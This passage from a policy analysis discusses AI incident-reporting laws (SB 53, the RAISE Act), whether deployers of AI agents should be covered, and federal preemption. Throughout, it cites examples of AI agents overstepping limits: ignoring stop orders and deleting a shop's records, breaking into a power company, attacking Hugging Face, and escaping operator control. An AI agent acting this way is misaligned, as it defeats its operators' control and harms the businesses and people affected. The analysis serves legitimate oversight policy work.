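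These recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". A California bill that passes in 2027 by an ordinary majority would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

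### Would wider reporting include customers' agents?

A broader reporting requirement would cover agents run by a developer's customers unless the legislature specifically excluded them. SB 53 already requires a developer to report incidents that pertain to its models, whoever runs the agent. If the legislature removed only the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury, a developer might have to report an agent that ignored a shop's order to stop and deleted the shop's stock records.

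Newsom's order may have had a narrower aim, since its example was an attack by a developer's own agents. CalMatters describes the request as covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which doesn't settle whether it did. A bill could limit the new category to incidents during a developer's training, testing or internal use. The state would then not receive reports of trivial failures at shops, but the category would also exclude a customer's agent that broke into a power company without hurting anyone.

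In either version, the developer would make the report, so the 48-hour deadline wouldn't help much when the developer doesn't know what happened. In the forklift accident, the developer learned of the ignored order only on day 20. Its report to Cal OES would be due on day 22 instead of day 35, but the state would still have heard nothing for the first 20 days.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms, and companies that agents had breached. That is a reason to collect reports from more than one kind of company. A legislature could require a deployer to notify the model's developer, or the state, when it loses control of an agent and someone is hurt. This duty would cost the furniture shop nothing in most years. The EU's AI Act similarly requires deployers of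 systems it classes as high-risk to inform the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident.

### Three other new laws

Two California laws from September 2026 and one from Illinois do little to change a deployer's position. SB 813 sets up a system for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models and systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. CalMatters points out that neither law requires companies to use these auditors. Because the laws cover systems as well as models, the returns firm could choose to have its whole agent audited, including the scaffold, and a bank could insist on such an audit before it buys. Illinois's SB 315 is the same kind of law as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three as laws on the most powerful models. Deployers may learn something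 about their suppliers from the independent audits that Illinois requires, if developers publish the results.

### Should the laws cover more companies?

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Their account of SB 53 includes the main argument for a narrow scope, that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. A furniture shop, for example, can't assess whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, so a framework in which it tried to do so would be worthless. Several of the contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in which companies the law covers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES.

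The other argument for a narrow scope is the work of compliance and review. If 100,000 businesses in California ran agents and each spent 20 hours a year on a safety framework, they would spend 2 million hours, the work of about 1,100 full-time employees. If Cal OES spent an hour reading each framework, it would need about 55 more staff, and most of the frameworks would cover routine tasks such as refunds. SB 53's findings mention the same concern for smaller companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected even to the present law, complaining that it made developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. That complaint is weaker after a year of real intrusions by developers' agents, but it still has some force when applied to a shop.

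One reason to widen the laws' scope is that deployers control settings that affect how much harm an agent can do. Suppose two banks run payment agents on the same model, so everything the developer has published about it applies equally to both. One bank limits its agent's total transfers to $1 million a day, and the other sets no limit. The first bank's agent would have to steal the maximum every day for more than 1,000 days before the loss passed $1 billion, while the second bank's agent might take that much in one night.

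Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, calls AI safety "a system and deployment issue" in IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise*, an article about the 2026 International AI Safety Report. She observes that failures now tend to happen between components, and warns that human oversight becomes symbolic when the people in charge are overloaded or lack information. IBM has an interest in this view because it sells software that companies use to manage their AI, but the point about the two banks doesn't depend on who makes it.

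In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require hosting services, deployers and users, as well as developers, to "secure the systems they control". OpenAI could gain from sharing responsibility with its customers, especially while California is suing it. Its main example, the Hugging Face attack, is also a poor fit because OpenAI itself was running the agents. But limiting the duty to systems "they control" is sensible, because it would make the shop responsible for its passwords and refund limits and the developer responsible for the model.

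Much of the disagreement is about which company can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost, a test that lawyers associate with Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). For help with weapons, that company is nearly always the developer, which can protect every customer by training a model once to refuse. For an agent that makes payments it shouldn't, it's often the deployer. A bank can set a transfer limit in an afternoon, but a developer would have to learn what normal payments look like at every bank it supplies. For an agent that escapes its operator's control, it may be both the developer and the deployer.

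Supporters of the narrow scope can reply that other laws already cover the deployers SB 53 leaves out. A bank that lets an agent empty its customers' accounts faces banking regulators, contract claims and negligence lawsuits, even for losses far below $1 billion. This reply is convincing on compensation and ordinary care but less so on sharing information, because a bank supervisor may never tell Cal OES or the model's developer what the agent did.

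In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should regulate large developers as companies, instead of regulating individual models or uses. Training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, because developers also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Rules on uses burden many ordinary businesses. Some of the worst risks come from a developer's conduct as a whole, such as how it protects its secrets and uses its models in-house. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggested that the law cover companies based on a company-wide measure, such as yearly spending on AI research and development.

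SB 53 already does this in part, since its revenue test applies to the company. A test based on research spending would still exempt the furniture shop but could cover large agent builders. For example, a coding company that spent $2 billion a year improving other developers' models could be covered without any dispute over whose operations count. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a similar proposal in California, a ballot initiative that would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", meaning companies above a certain scale that do substantial AI research and development in the state.

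An entity test based on spending can miss dangerous companies that spend little. A 12-person firm could download a powerful open-weight model, connect it to the controls of a water system and spend almost nothing on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would leave that firm to other laws. To cover it, a legislature would need a test based on what the agent is allowed to do, such as operating critical infrastructure or moving more than a fixed sum without approval. That test would exempt nearly all shops, and it seems a better basis for deployers' duties than compute or revenue.

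### How Washington could remove or freeze the laws

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, opposing many state AI laws. He created a task force in the Justice Department to sue over them, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, but Trump also asked for a draft federal law that would override conflicting ones.

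A lawsuit could succeed only on some other legal ground. Challengers could argue that the laws burden interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers outside California raised nearly all of those pigs. Challengers could also argue that requiring companies to publish a framework forces them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X Corp., the social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they moderated hate speech. California could answer that a developer's framework concerns the safety of its own product, which is less contentious than what counts as hate speech. Even a successful challenge to the frameworks might leave the requirement for confidential incident reports in place. Under New York's bill, the rest of the Act stays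 in force if a court strikes down one part.

Congress could do much more. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a critical blog post from AI Central, senators were also drafting a bill in September 2026 that would require frontier developers to design products to minimise catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments. The post argues that such duties favour the big labs, which can afford the lawyers.

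The details of any clause on state law in a federal law would matter more to deployers than the federal duties themselves. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's approach or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If Congress set a floor, states could still add their own duties.

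| What Congress might enact | Developers' present state duties | A new state law on deployers |
|---|---|---|
| A federal minimum that states may exceed | Continue | Allowed |
| A ban on state rules for developers of frontier models | End | Probably allowed |
| A ban on all state AI safety rules | End | Not allowed |
| A pause on new state AI laws | Continue | Blocked during the pause |

If a ban on state AI regulation covered only developers, states could regulate the furniture shop that deploys an agent but not the company that trained the agent's model, which would be a strange result. A pause on new state AI laws would leave both statutes as they are, without coverage of deployers.

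Congress could also leave developers without state or federal rules for a time, if it overrode the state laws immediately but the federal duties had to wait for certified assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, warns that the framework's main requirements rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist and will take years to put in place.

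The White House has begun to build its own reporting system without waiting for Congress. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. The federal process doesn't displace state law, but California or New York could accept federal guidance on incident reports as a substitute for its own reporting rules if the guidance is strict enough. In New York, a developer that chose this route and then failed to follow the guidance would violate the RAISE Act. Like the state processes, the federal one applies to developers, so a deployer whose agent caused an incident would still not have to report it.
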